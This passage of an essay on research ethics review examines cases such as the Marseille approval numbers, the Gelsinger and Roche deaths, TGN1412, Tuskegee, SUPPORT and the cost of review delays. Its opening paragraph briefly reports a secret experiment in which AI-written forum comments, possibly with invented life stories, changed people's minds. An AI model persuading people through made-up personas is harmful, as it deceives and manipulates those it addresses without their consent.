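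The value of the results is also doubtful. The AI comments reportedly changed minds three to six times as often as human ones, but Willison points out that people allowed to invent a life story might also be more persuasive than people who stick to the truth. In any case, the researchers had to keep the experiment secret from the forum's members, but they could still have told their own ethics commission about the change of plan.

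### One approval number in Marseille

Researchers at the Institut Hospitalo-Universitaire Méditerranée Infection, a research hospital in Marseille, cited the same ethics approval for hundreds of different studies. Its head, Didier Raoult, had drawn wide attention in 2020 by promoting hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for Covid-19. Frank, Florens and colleagues noticed identical approval numbers in unrelated papers and examined 456 of the hospital's studies (*Raising concerns on questionable ethics approvals*, 2023). One number, 09-022, appeared in 248 of them. The subjects of those studies included children, obese patients and healthy volunteers, in countries including France, Senegal and Saudi Arabia. Another 39 papers described research on people but gave no approval number.

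Many papers can legitimately use one approval if they all report work that the committee approved. In 2023 Frank's team had seen only an outline of 09-022, so it could not fully check whether the papers citing it did. It later obtained the document and described it in *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance in publications* (Frank, Bik and colleagues, 2026). The committee had approved growing bacteria from stool samples that a hospital laboratory already had, and had ruled out collecting new samples for the research. Yet researchers citing 09-022 had taken urine samples and vaginal swabs, and had often collected samples abroad. By April 2026, 258 papers cited 09-022. Frank's team judged that 235 of them fell outside the approval and 15 might fit it, and could not classify the other eight.

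The team used France's procedure for public access to official records to seek other approvals. In total, it recovered 23, which were cited in 374 papers. About 300 of these papers described work that did not match the approval (the study gives both 283 and 304). One approval, dated January 2020, was for a survey of how people medicate themselves, but researchers cited it for a trial of hydroxychloroquine in 80 Covid patients.

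The institute's own committee gave most of these approvals. Government inspectors found that its six members were close to the institute or had a direct interest in its research, and that the committee's form did not include the study protocol. French law requires a separate regional committee to approve research that goes beyond ordinary care, and any change to the design needs a new approval.

According to its critics, the institute says much of the work needed no such approval because it used samples from ordinary care. In a preprint that has since been withdrawn, two of its researchers cited a review by an ethics committee at Aix-Marseille University that found possible problems in only two of 269 papers. A university representative told editors at the publisher PLOS that one study was retrospective, although its authors had described it as prospective, meaning planned before the data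 existed. A representative also argued that collecting lice from people's bodies was not research on people.

The first argument is sound for some papers, since French law treats leftover samples differently. Journal editors also cleared 18 papers that Frank's team had reported, and the team accepted their explanations. But leftover samples cannot explain the 426 papers in which Frank's team found problems with research on healthy volunteers, who were not there for treatment. The PLOS editors rejected the argument about lice.

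Frank's team has been in open conflict with the institute for years, so it is not a neutral judge. It also had to work largely from published papers, which often leave out details. Outside findings therefore carry more weight. A report commissioned by the university found that seven of the eight papers it examined broke French law. The eighth cited the wrong approval, and its authors could not produce the right one. In May 2025 France's national body for evaluating research found systematic breaches of the rules on human research under Raoult's leadership.

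By April 2026 journals had retracted 64 papers and attached an expression of concern, a warning about unresolved doubts, to another 270. Most of the 853 papers that Frank's team now questions had received neither. Journals had been slow from the start, and 19 of the 85 that the team first contacted replied. One journal, which had many of the institute's staff on its editorial board, had published 135 of the suspect studies.

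### What lets a later check catch a departure

The French medicines regulator stopped one of the Marseille studies while it was under way. Researchers were taking rectal and vaginal swabs from medical students at the institute, who were in a weak position to refuse. The institute's committee had approved this only on condition that an independent regional committee also agreed. According to the regulator, the institute gave inspectors a version of the approval document without that condition. The inspectors compared it with the original, and in June 2022 the regulator used its legal powers to halt the study.

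The regulator could do this because it had a source of information that the researchers did not control, staff whose job was to inspect, and the authority to stop what they found. The Zurich commission could not have stopped the Reddit experiment even if a worried member had come across the comments. In Denmark, the committees already had the protocols, and the articles were in medical libraries, but someone had to be assigned to compare them.

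That task need not be large. If 235 of the 258 papers citing approval 09-022 fell outside its scope, an auditor who picked two at random would have had a 99 percent chance of finding at least one such paper. A board that checked a few finished studies each year would miss many isolated departures from approved plans, but it would probably notice repeated ones. It could concentrate on studies with real risks and skip most harmless surveys.

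The auditor also needs the approval documents, and Frank's team waited more than a year for some of them. The team proposes that researchers send the approval document to the journal with their paper. An editor could then compare the paper with what the committee approved, but by then the samples have been taken. To protect participants, someone has to make that comparison during the study, as a data monitoring committee does.

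## Harmful studies that boards approved

When an approved study injures someone, people ask whether the board should have stopped it. The answer depends on why the board said yes. Four explanations cover most cases:

- The applicant kept an important fact from the board.
- The fact was available, but nobody looked for it.
- Nobody could have predicted the harm from what was known at the time.
- The board knew the facts and shared the applicant's values, which other people later rejected.

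The remedy depends on why the board approved a harmful study. Diligent members can find a relevant paper in a library, but they can do little about a false progress report. Adding experts may not help if they think as the applicant does.

### How often approved trials cause serious harm

Famous disasters are a poor guide to how often trials go wrong. The best figures are for phase I trials with healthy volunteers, who don't stand to benefit medically. In 2015, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues analyzed 394 such trials in the *BMJ*, all run by Pfizer at its own clinics. None of the 11,028 people who took a drug died or had a life-threatening reaction. There were 34 serious adverse events, and the researchers attributed 11 to the drugs and seven to study procedures, or about one research-related event for every 600 volunteers.

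The absence of deaths among 11,028 people does not rule out a risk of death. If one volunteer in 3,700 died on average, there would still be a 5 percent chance of no deaths in a group that size. Pfizer's clinics may also have been safer than most. But a wider count is reassuring too. In 2016 the European Medicines Agency estimated that about 305,000 people had taken part in 14,700 phase I trials in the European Union since 2005. About 3,100 of those trials gave a drug to people for the first time. The agency counted two severe incidents, in London and Rennes, or roughly one for every 1,500 first-in-human trials.

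Trials with sick patients are more dangerous. In phase I cancer trials between 1991 and 2002, about one patient in 200 died from the toxic effects of treatment, though participants had some hope of benefit.

All such rates depend on researchers reporting what happens. By February 2000, more than 4,000 patients had taken part in studies of gene transfer, which puts new genetic material into a person's cells, and only one death had been directly attributed to it. But when federal agencies reminded researchers of their duty to report serious problems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) soon received nearly 700 reports, including some of earlier deaths, according to Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case*. Many of these patients were already very ill, so the treatment may not have killed them, but the NIH could not have judged that without the reports.

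The rate of harm is also a different measure from the rate of false approvals. Someone may die in a trial that a board was right to approve. A board can also wrongly approve a trial that harms nobody, for example one too badly designed to teach anyone anything.

### Jesse Gelsinger and the missing side effects

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old with a mild form of OTC deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the liver fails to clear ammonia from the blood. Diet and drugs generally controlled it. In September 1999 he joined a University of Pennsylvania trial that used a modified cold virus to carry a working gene into the liver. The researchers wanted to find a safe dose and did not expect the volunteers to benefit. Gelsinger hoped to help babies born with the severe form. He was the eighteenth volunteer, and he died four days after the infusion from an overwhelming immune reaction to the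 virus.

Several bodies had reviewed the plan. An NIH advisory committee approved it in 1995 by 12 votes to 1, with four abstentions, after some members questioned infusing so much virus directly into the livers of people who were only mildly ill. The researchers agreed to infuse it into the bloodstream instead. The FDA later asked them to switch back to the liver, reasoning that the virus would travel there anyway. Steinbrook reports that the committee did not hear about the change.

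The boards at the university and at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia also approved the trial. They then depended on the researchers for news of how it was going. The protocol graded side effects by severity, and if even one person had a grade III reaction, the researchers were supposed to halt the study. In FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002), sent to the trial's sponsor, James Wilson, officials compared the annual reports to the university's board with the volunteers' medical results:

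- In August 1997 Wilson reported that no subjects had experienced adverse effects. All three of the first volunteers had had mild ones.
- In August 1998 he reported no significant toxicity. In June one volunteer had had a grade III liver reaction, with one enzyme at 7.9 times the upper limit of normal. A table of side effects covered only the first 48 hours after each infusion.
- In August 1999 he wrote that "all participants have remained well". Six volunteers had had grade III reactions since the previous report.

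Gelsinger received the virus five weeks after that last letter.

The researchers had also loosened the entry rules. The preface to a revised protocol was supposed to list every change. It listed dozens, but left out a rise in the permitted level of blood ammonia, from 50 to 70 micromoles, and the removal of a rule excluding people with a history of liver disease. FDA's *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000) states that the omission "obscured" the second change from the boards. A board member could have found the new ammonia limit on page 19 by comparing the two versions. Gelsinger's level was 91 on the day before the infusion, too high under either limit. Wilson later told Scientific American that the protocol had not made clear when participants had to meet the limit.

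Board members could hardly have discovered the unreported reactions without asking for the laboratory results, and they had no obvious reason to ask. The FDA knew more. It had discussed two volunteers' grade III reactions with the researchers and let the researchers continue, and it had received a report of further grade III reactions.

The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the government's allegations. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005), prosecutors alleged false statements to the boards, the FDA and the NIH. The university and a Washington hospital that employed one of the researchers each paid more than $500,000. Both institutions and the three researchers denied wrongdoing.

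If the FDA's comparison is accurate, this was a false approval caused by withheld facts. Those facts could not have affected the boards' original decision, because nobody had yet received the virus. They affected the renewals in 1998 and 1999, which explains why the trial was still running when Gelsinger arrived. It is less certain that they would have warned anyone of a death. The earlier volunteers had recovered, and the monkeys that died had received about 15 times Gelsinger's dose for their weight. Another volunteer recovered from the same dose as Gelsinger's, and the reason for the difference remains unknown, according to *Cytokine Responses to Adenovirus and Adenovirus Vectors*, a 2022 review. The university has always maintained that the death was unforeseeable. It may have been, but the stopping rule required the researchers to stop when they saw a warning sign, whether or not they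 could foresee a death.

IFP instead treats the case as evidence for independent boards, which do not answer to a university. Wilson had founded a company that helped to fund his institute and stood to gain from the research, and the university owned shares in the company. These interests may well have made the researchers or the university less cautious, but an independent board would have received the same letters. The settlement addressed this problem more directly by appointing a monitor to make sure that safety findings from Wilson's animal research reached the board.

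### Ellen Roche and the papers from the 1950s

Ellen Roche was a healthy 24-year-old technician at the Johns Hopkins asthma and allergy centre. In May 2001, in a study of how healthy lungs resist asthma attacks, she inhaled hexamethonium, a drug once prescribed for high blood pressure. Her lungs failed, and she died on 2 June.

The lead researcher, Alkis Togias, had given the board four published reports in which 20 people inhaled the drug without apparent harm. Even taken at face value, this was weak evidence. If the drug seriously injured one person in ten, there would still be a 12 percent chance that none of the 20 would be seriously injured. The reports were also incomplete. At least one volunteer in a 1978 study had reacted badly, but the researchers did not attribute the reaction to the drug and left it out of their paper.

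Doctors in the 1950s had described lung damage in patients taking hexamethonium. OHRP's *Human Subjects Protections Under Multiple Project Assurance (MPA) M-1011* (2001), a letter to the university, states that the connection could have been found through routine database and internet searches and in recent textbooks on lung disease. Togias had searched a medical database and consulted standard textbooks without finding it. After Roche was in hospital, he came across a website that mentioned it.

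The board did not look either, and Hopkins officials explained that it had relied on a researcher it knew to be experienced, much as the members of St. Swithin's gave the benefit of the doubt to applicants they knew. Togias's lawyer said Togias had relied on the board to tell him whether he needed the FDA's permission. According to *How Johns Hopkins University Medical Institutions responded* (2001), both Togias and the board thought he did not, because the study examined how the body works and did not test a treatment. An FDA reviewer might have asked for the toxicity data that the board had not requested. The board also did not know that the drug came from a chemical supplier and was labeled for laboratory use only.

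The full board never discussed the study at a meeting, although the rules required it to. OHRP found that this was normal at Hopkins, where members did not discuss most new protocols individually. The medical school's own boards had not yet written minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings.

The researchers missed another chance to prevent the death when the first volunteer to inhale hexamethonium had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days. Togias put this down to a cold. The researchers did not promptly tell the board about the symptoms, and they gave the drug to other volunteers before the symptoms had cleared up.

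The university's own investigators concluded that the board had too little evidence to be confident the drug was safe, and should not have approved the consent form. OHRP agreed and suspended almost all federally funded research on people at Hopkins. The university accepted much of the criticism of the study but called the suspension unwarranted, pointing out that tens of thousands of people had taken part in its research and only Roche had died. That record is relevant to how dangerous the university's research was overall, but it is a weak defence of the board, because a board that seldom discusses protocols can have a good safety record as long as its researchers are careful.

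Roche's death is the clearest case where information was available but nobody looked for it. The board could not have known about the unreported reaction in 1978, but it could have found the papers from the 1950s and asked for the missing toxicity data.

### TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474

In March 2006, six healthy men at a research unit in a London hospital received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells. The German company TeGenero hoped to use it to treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. According to *Previous trial disasters resulted in major changes*, all six became critically ill after their first injection. Their immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory signals, and several of their organs began to fail. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

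The UK's drug regulator and an ethics committee had both approved the trial. They had good reason to think it safe, since the file showed that monkeys had tolerated 500 times the dose without falling ill. Afterwards the regulator found no contamination and no error in the dose, and concluded that the most likely cause of the disaster was an unpredicted biological effect of the drug in humans. The government set up a group of experts under Gordon Duff to learn from what had happened. The group found that the company's animal and laboratory tests had met the requirements of the time but had not predicted a safe dose.

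Later experiments support the view that the reaction was hard to foresee. The immune cells that caused it in humans carry a surface molecule that the same cells in monkeys lack, so the antibody had no target on the monkeys' cells. Laboratory tests on human cells had not revealed the danger either. Scientists reproduced the reaction only when they fixed the antibody to a surface instead of mixing it with the cells in solution.

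But most of the injuries were avoidable. Staff gave the infusions about ten minutes apart, so all six men had received the drug before anyone knew how the first would respond. If staff had waited until the next day to give the second infusion, they would probably have injured one man instead of six. A committee member could have asked about the interval without knowing any immunology.

The starting dose is harder to judge. TeGenero took the dose that was safe in monkeys and reduced it by a wide margin. Duff's group later recommended also working up from the smallest dose likely to have any effect in humans. Scientists estimated from data on how strongly the antibody binds that the first dose would have occupied about 90 percent of the antibody's targets, and that a more cautious starting dose would have been roughly a hundred times smaller. The committee could have asked for that calculation,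 but regulators did not expect it at the time.

The trial in Rennes, France, went wrong more slowly. It tested BIA 10-2474, a possible painkiller made by the Portuguese company Bial that blocked an enzyme called FAAH. Other companies had tested FAAH blockers without serious safety problems. By January 2016 more than 80 volunteers had taken BIA 10-2474 without serious harm, some in a single dose of up to 100 milligrams and others in doses of up to 20 milligrams a day for ten days. In the next group, six men took 50 milligrams a day. On the fifth day one of them went to hospital with neurological symptoms. He later died, and four of the other five also became ill.

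An expert committee appointed by the French drug regulator concluded that the drug had probably acted on something in the brain other than its intended target. The animal tests had not clearly pointed to this. Government inspectors found that the trial's authorisation had complied with the rules. They mainly criticised Biotrial, the company running the trial. Its staff had given the other volunteers a sixth dose the morning after the first man went to hospital, without finding out how he was or telling them what had happened. Biotrial and Bial also took three days to inform the regulator.

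The experts criticised parts of the plan that reviewers had approved. A few milligrams a day were probably enough to block the enzyme completely, so 50 milligrams could add little to the intended effect and might cause unintended ones. Researchers often exceed the useful dose on purpose to find out how much margin for error patients will have, but the jump from 20 to 50 milligrams was large for a drug that had already reached its full intended effect. The experts also thought the volunteers needed thorough tests of mental functioning because the drug acted on the brain.

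The harms in both trials belong mainly among those that nobody could foresee, because the inquiries found no warning that reviewers had clearly missed. Reviewers could still have limited the damage, because waiting between volunteers, raising doses in small steps and stopping at the first serious illness help protect against dangers that nobody has thought of. After the death and injuries in Rennes, the European Medicines Agency strengthened its guidance on these precautions in first-in-human trials.

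### The 1969 review of the Tuskegee study

When experts reviewed the Tuskegee study in 1969, the Public Health Service had been watching men with syphilis go without proper treatment for 37 years, so the experts did not need to predict its effects. In the mid-1960s Peter Buxtun, who traced venereal infections for the Service in San Francisco, had told his superiors that the study was unethical. Nix, writing for History.com, reports that they formed a committee in response.

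The panel met on 6 February 1969 for just over three hours. Four of its five members were doctors, and the fifth was a researcher from the Milbank Memorial Fund, a foundation that had helped pay for the men's burials in return for autopsies. Of the 12 other people in the room, 11 worked for the government agency that was running the study, and the other had helped run it in the 1950s.

The Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge I* (1973) summarizes the meeting. Members heard how the study had begun, how the survivors were faring, and that syphilis had been the primary cause of death for only seven men. Later estimates ranged from 28 to more than 100. Members could have learned more from the Service's own publications. In 1936 its scientists had reported that the untreated men were far sicker than men without syphilis, and in 1950 one of its doctors wrote that the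 Service had "shortened their lives". The study seems never to have had a protocol for members to read.

The committee considered treating the survivors but worried that penicillin might cause a dangerous reaction in men with heart or nerve damage. It concluded that nobody should repeat such a study, that there were still medical facts to learn from this one, and that doctors should treat the men only if they showed signs of active disease.

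One member disagreed. Jay Katz, a doctor who taught at Yale Law School and sat on the 1973 panel, drew on a longer transcript of the meeting in *Reservations About the Panel Report on Charge I*. He found that this member had repeatedly told the others they had a moral obligation to treat the men. The others did not act on this. They were partly concerned about public criticism, and seemed reassured by the suggestion that good relations with the local medical society would take care of it.

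The 1973 panel concluded that the study had been unethical from the start and that the men should have been offered penicillin by 1953 at the latest. It also faulted the 1969 review for spending only three hours on such a sensitive subject and for not including lawyers and other people from outside medicine on the committee.

The members had somewhat misleading figures on deaths, but better figures would probably not have changed the outcome. They knew that the men had syphilis, that the Service was studying them instead of treating them, and that such a study should never happen again. That was enough for Buxtun and the dissenting member to object. The committee therefore wrongly approved the study mainly because it shared the values of the people it was reviewing.

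The usual excuse, that people thought differently in those days, is much weaker for the 1969 decision than for those of 1932. The 1973 panel acknowledged that it was judging the 1932 decisions with hindsight. By 1969, the Public Health Service had required prior review of other people's research for three years, though Katz found that it had not applied the requirement to this study. When newspapers described the study in 1972, the public condemned it at once. Not everyone alive at the time shared the committee's values, which were those of a profession and an agency.

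Shared values can also be mistaken for a technical judgement. The committee debated whether to treat the men and discussed the danger of a reaction to penicillin, which was a real medical question. But the members seem not to have considered asking the men if they wanted treatment. Katz considered the argument over treatment beside the point, because the men could have decided for themselves if somebody had told them what they had and what could be done about it.

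### The SUPPORT trial, where experts still disagree

Very premature babies need extra oxygen, but too much can damage their eyes, and too little can damage the brain or kill them. In the early 2000s many American hospitals aimed for a blood oxygen level between 85 and 95 percent, and nobody knew which part of that range was best. From 2005 to 2009, the SUPPORT trial, which more than 20 boards approved, assigned 1,316 babies at random to the lower part of the range (85 to 89 percent) or the higher part (91 to 95).

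Severe eye disease affected 8.6 percent of the surviving babies in the lower group and 17.9 percent in the higher group. But 19.9 percent of the lower group died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2 percent of the higher group.

In March 2013 OHRP told the University of Alabama at Birmingham, which had led the trial, that its consent form had not adequately warned parents of the risks of blindness, brain damage and death. According to the form, there was no predictable increase in risk because all the treatments in the study were standard care.

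Forty-six ethicists and paediatricians defended the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as did the head of the NIH, which had funded it. They argued that a baby outside the trial would also have received oxygen in the same range, with the same unknown risks. Before the trial, doctors had no good evidence that the lower part of the range was deadlier. Babies in both groups also survived at least as often as similar babies who were not enrolled, although healthier babies may have been more likely to be enrolled. The defenders feared that alarming consent forms would discourage hospitals from comparing common treatments, and that doctors would keep choosing between them by habit.

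Another 45 scholars wrote to the journal in support of OHRP. They pointed out that the trial changed how doctors treated the babies. Without it, a doctor could have aimed for any oxygen level in the range and adjusted it for each child, but the trial randomly assigned each baby to stay in the upper or lower half. The researchers had also planned from the beginning to count deaths because they thought the oxygen level might affect survival, and that possibility gave parents a reason to want to know.

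Both sides knew the trial's design, the wording of the forms and the results. They disagreed about what to compare the trial with, as people later did over the vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau. The trial may have added no risk on average compared with the ordinary range of care, but it could have made a particular baby either safer or less safe than under the care that baby's doctor would have chosen.

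The study's defenders have the better argument about the design, since doctors needed the answer and were already using both oxygen levels. Their case is weaker on the consent forms, some of which said that a lower oxygen level might protect babies' eyes but not that it might also increase the risk of death. Even a parent with no theory of comparative risk could see that this was one-sided, and a board could have corrected it by adding a sentence.

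OHRP stood by its criticism but in June 2013 suspended its action against the university while it worked on clearer guidance. In the draft it published in 2014, it generally counted the risks of the standard treatments being compared as risks of the study. Some families also sued but lost because they could not prove that the trial had caused their children's injuries, so the courts never had to decide whether the boards had been right to approve the forms.

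## Wrongful refusals, delay, and whether review protects people

The defenders of SUPPORT also worried about trials that hospitals might never start. A wrongful refusal or a long delay harms patients outside the study, who seldom learn that they could have had a treatment sooner.

Carl Schneider, a law professor, argues in *The Censor's Hand* that this harm outweighs whatever good boards do. In the summary by CBHD, a bioethics centre, boards "delay, distort, and deter" research that could save lives, and it is doubtful that they help subjects. In his book, Simon Whitney, a doctor, blames the system's design rather than the people in it. One fault he identifies, according to City Journal's *Unblocking Medical Breakthroughs*, is that applicants cannot appeal a refusal to a higher body.

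The historian Zachary Schrag argues against ethics review in the social sciences, where a study may consist of interviews and the main loss from blocking or delaying it is knowledge. Schrag (2011) quotes an early warning from the sociologist Gresham Sykes that committees might be unable to judge specialised work, or might become "a mere rubber stamp". A board can do both, by objecting needlessly to a historian's interview questions and then approving a drug trial that none of its members understands. The experiment by Ceci, Peters and Plotkin supports part of Schrag's case, since boards refused studies of discrimination largely because of how the findings might be used.

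### Estimating deaths from delay

An Australian team made an early attempt to estimate how many lives were lost to delays in ethics review. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and survival was improving by roughly 1 percent annually, or 360 people. Ethics review had delayed one cancer trial by two months, a sixth of a year, so the team attributed a sixth of 360, or 60 deaths a year, to such delays. The team in effect assumed that all progress against cancer depended on Australian trials delayed by Australian ethics committees.

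In 2011 Whitney and Schneider published a more careful method, using the ISIS-2 trial as their example. Between 1985 and 1987, ISIS-2 tested aspirin and streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, on about 17,200 heart-attack patients in 16 countries. The treatment cut deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease over five weeks by 42 percent. British doctors could enrol a patient after briefly mentioning that research was involved, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. Britain enrolled about 6,000 people, and the much larger United States enrolled about 400.

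Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, sets out the calculation before criticising it:

deaths = eligible patients per month × fall in the death rate × months of delay × rise in use of the treatment

19,633 × 0.056 × 8 × 0.75 ≈ 6,600

Whitney and Schneider's own figure is 6,538, presumably because they multiplied before rounding. They got the four inputs as follows:

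- American hospitals admitted 760,000 heart-attack patients in 1987, and about 31 percent of such patients were suitable for the treatment. That makes 19,633 a month.
- The treatment lowered the death rate by 5.6 percentage points.
- American doctors enrolled 12 patients a month and British doctors 177. If the Americans had matched the British, the trial would have finished eight months sooner.
- Fewer than 1 percent of American cardiologists used such drugs on heart-attack patients before the trial. By 1998, 76 percent of suitable patients received them.

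The last input accounts for how slowly doctors change their habits. If a delay postpones the whole rise in use by eight months, the same number of patients miss out whether the rise takes two years or ten.

The estimate depends on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. City Journal gives a range of 3,600 to 10,000 deaths. If American doctors had enrolled as many patients per head of population as the British, the trial would have finished about 20 months sooner, and the formula would give roughly 16,000 deaths. On the other side, an Italian trial of nearly 12,000 patients had already reported in 1986 that streptokinase saved lives, so some of the rise in its use would probably have happened even if ISIS-2 had finished late.

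### What the estimate can support

Hunter, a bioethicist, objects first that at least some of the delay in ISIS-2, and perhaps most of it, came from asking patients for proper consent, which researchers should do whether or not a board requires it. This is right but incomplete. A frightened person having a heart attack may understand less from 1,750 words than from 150, so some of the delay may not have improved consent.

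Hunter also points out that ISIS-2 was an unusually successful trial, and that delaying a trial of a useless drug causes no deaths. Both points lower the average number of deaths caused by delay, but not to zero. In New South Wales in 2012, applications spent an average of 77 days in review, 45 with the committee and 32 with the researchers. Hunter calculates that a delay of that length to ISIS-2 would have caused 2,087 deaths. If only one trial in 100 were as valuable as ISIS-2 and the other 99 saved nobody, the average would still be about 21 deaths per trial.

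The third objection is that researchers do other work while they wait, so review hardly reduces the total amount of research. A team with two studies can start one while a board reads the other, and it loses little if its output is limited only by its own time. The argument is weaker for a trial like ISIS-2, where progress depended on how fast patients enrolled. It also assumes that the work researchers turn to is about as valuable as the work they put off.

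Whitney and Schneider called their method a first attempt and said that a full analysis should also count the lives that regulation saves. Their example shows that delaying a very good trial can kill far more people than most research scandals have. Some later critics have wrongly treated it as an estimate of the harm done by the whole review system.

### The Michigan checklist

The case critics cite most often began when a board decided that a project needed no review. In September 2003 Peter Pronovost, an anaesthetist at Johns Hopkins, applied to the university's board with a plan to make Michigan's intensive-care units safer. Doctors in these units often run a tube into a large vein, and bacteria can get in with it. Pronovost's checklist had five steps, which included washing their hands and putting on a sterile gown and gloves. According to Foubister, 103 units took part. Gawande (2007)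 reported in *A Lifesaving Checklist* that infections fell by two-thirds within three months and that the programme saved more than 1,500 lives in 18 months.

The Hopkins board had classed the project as exempt. After Pronovost's team published its results in 2006, somebody complained to OHRP, which ruled in July 2007 that the board had been wrong. OHRP explained that the board had used an exemption for research on existing records, but the hospitals had not yet collected the data. The application listed hypotheses to test and stated that the project would "involve human subjects". OHRP counted the doctors and nurses as subjects along with their patients.

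The university then told Pronovost to suspend the project, which OHRP acknowledged in a letter that November. In a second letter the same day, OHRP noted that the Michigan hospital association had advised hospitals to stop all project activities until a board approved them.

Atul Gawande, a surgeon and writer, told readers of the *New York Times* that OHRP had "shut the program down", and there was considerable outcry. Greg Koski (2008), who had once run OHRP and was hardly neutral, replied in *Tipping Point, Over the Top, or Just Noncompliance as Usual?* that Gawande had the facts wrong. He reported that Pronovost himself agreed the project was research and needed review under the rules. OHRP also said in January 2008 that hospitals were free to use the checklist simply to improve care, a statement the Society of Hospital Medicine reproduced with some scorn. According to *Quest for Excellence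 Hits Ethical Impasse*, the Michigan project's director had explained that hospitals might well be following the same steps as ordinary care but were recording no data for the project.

OHRP closed the case in February 2008. The checklist had become normal practice in Michigan, so the hospitals no longer needed a board's approval. OHRP added that the original study would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent. In an announcement, OHRP urged hospitals nationwide to adopt the programme, and its acting director said that the regulations "should not have inhibited this activity".

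The programme had saved 1,500 lives before the halt began, so the halt did not cause 1,500 deaths. Hospitals lost some months of data, which may have mattered because the programme worked partly by tracking infections. No board had refused the project, and a single reviewer could probably have avoided the dispute by approving it in 2003.

The case is better evidence against the rule that triggered the review. A hospital needed a board's approval only if it studied the results, so the rule burdened the hospitals that were most careful to find out whether their changes worked. It may also have made researchers wary. *Indwelling Catheter QI Procedures* (2008), OHRP's reply to Pronovost, shows that by July 2008 he had asked federal officials for guidance on further plans to prevent these infections.

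### Harms that applicants avoid because they expect review

Review may also do good before a board has read anything, because a researcher who expects questions about a risky procedure may drop it or never propose the study. These effects don't appear in a board's files, but they could be larger than the effect of all its refusals.

Ceci, Peters and Plotkin had this kind of benefit in mind when they called the cost of review "sound insurance". The Association for Psychological Science's *Reviewing for Risk* criticises them for suggesting that reviews were worthwhile if they prevented "even a single case of malfeasance". The criticism is fair, because insurance is worth buying only if the premium is reasonable for the size and likelihood of the loss, and nobody has a good estimate of either. Expecting review can also deter good studies, for example when a junior researcher picks a less interesting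 question to avoid a year of correspondence.

More direct evidence comes from the letters that committees send to applicants. Hunter cites a study of these letters, and the harms we can infer that committees prevented were mostly minor.

If deterrence is the main benefit, boards may not need to read every application. Tax authorities deter a good deal of cheating by auditing a small share of returns. A board could let most low-risk studies start at once and examine a random sample closely, and applicants would still have a reason to behave well.

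### Who is blamed, and who pays

After Ellen Roche died, OHRP suspended almost all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins. A university faces no such penalty when its board takes six months to review a good trial. Suppose a trial has a 1 percent chance of killing a volunteer and will save 50 patients if it goes ahead. Few people would hesitate to approve it. But the board would have to answer for the death if the volunteer died, while if it refused the trial, the 50 patients would never know that its decision had affected them.

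A slow university board also loses neither money nor applicants, because universities generally fund their boards from the overheads on research grants and most of their researchers have to use the local board. IFP describes a study of a rare disease that used only samples already in storage. Approval took two and a half years, including an initial six months waiting for a university employee to draft the application. IFP chose the example to support its campaign, but it is hard to think of a danger in such a study that would justify the wait.

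Sponsors who can take their next trial elsewhere, and applicants who are also colleagues, push boards towards leniency. Whether a board becomes stricter or more lenient depends on who can make trouble for it. Federal inspectors can, which encourages boards to keep thorough records. Inspectors will read a study's consent form but are unlikely to recalculate its starting dose. This may be why a board can be strict and lax about the same study, spending an hour on the form while nobody asks about the dose.

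### How much federal inspectors see

Two federal agencies, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) and the FDA, inspect the roughly 2,300 US boards. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that OHRP aimed to make three to four routine inspections a year. At four a year, it would take more than 400 years to visit all of the roughly 1,640 organisations whose boards it oversees. Only three or four OHRP staff worked on compliance. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, which covered about 13 percent of organisations annually. Neither agency had assessed whether it was inspecting enough boards.

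The agencies also chose boards partly using unreliable figures. One organisation with eight boards reported the total number of protocols they had all reviewed as the figure for each board, so it appeared eight times as busy as it was.

An FDA inspector looks at up to three protocols, while OHRP sends eight to ten people who examine 30 to 50 studies and watch one or two meetings. The FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 4 percent of its inspections. OHRP found that the board had broken at least one rule in 52 percent of its routine ones. The agencies use different thresholds, and OHRP made only 29 routine inspections in those 12 years, but the gap suggests that more thorough inspections find more problems.

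FDA inspectors mostly find procedural problems. The most common complaints in the FDA's formal letters to boards were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. SACHRP (2023), the committee that advises the US health secretary on research with people, observed that FDA inspectors were unlikely to fault a board for misjudging the balance of risks and benefits. A board that documents its decisions properly could therefore pass every inspection while making poor moral judgements.

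GAO's most serious finding was that neither agency had assessed whether review protects people, although official bodies had been recommending such assessments since 1998. Federal officials had considered creating a national database of injuries and other medical problems in research, which might have let them compare boards. They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that such varied data would be a valid measure.

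### What has changed since 2023

GAO made four recommendations and listed three as still open in December 2025. OHRP was working on better data and a better way of choosing boards to inspect, but said staff cuts had slowed the work. The FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it selected for inspection. The FDA now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years. Inspecting every board that often would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times as many as the agency can manage.

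GAO closed the fourth recommendation, on measuring effectiveness, as implemented. GAO had asked the agencies to gather experts to examine possible measures and to adopt them "as appropriate". The agencies held the meetings, including a public one in October 2024 where experts discussed four approaches, but adopted none. Officials in 2026 are therefore little better able to tell whether review works than they were in 2023.

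The Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight (AEREO) complains in *The Problem* (University of Pennsylvania) that researchers have studied the burdens of review at length but its benefits hardly at all. To fill this gap, it wants to evaluate whether and how boards prevent harm, and how oversight affects researchers' conduct, their knowledge of ethics and the culture of their institutions. These are sensible things to measure, but the consortium is describing goals rather than results, and it acknowledges that measuring them is difficult.

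Even the burdens of review are less certain than the complaints suggest. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* found good evidence of them only for studies that needed approval from several local boards. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (2015), by Stuart Nicholls and colleagues, found that 53 percent of the papers it analysed examined how boards were set up and run, and 28 percent examined how long reviews took. Only 13 percent compared boards' performance with an existing standard or law.

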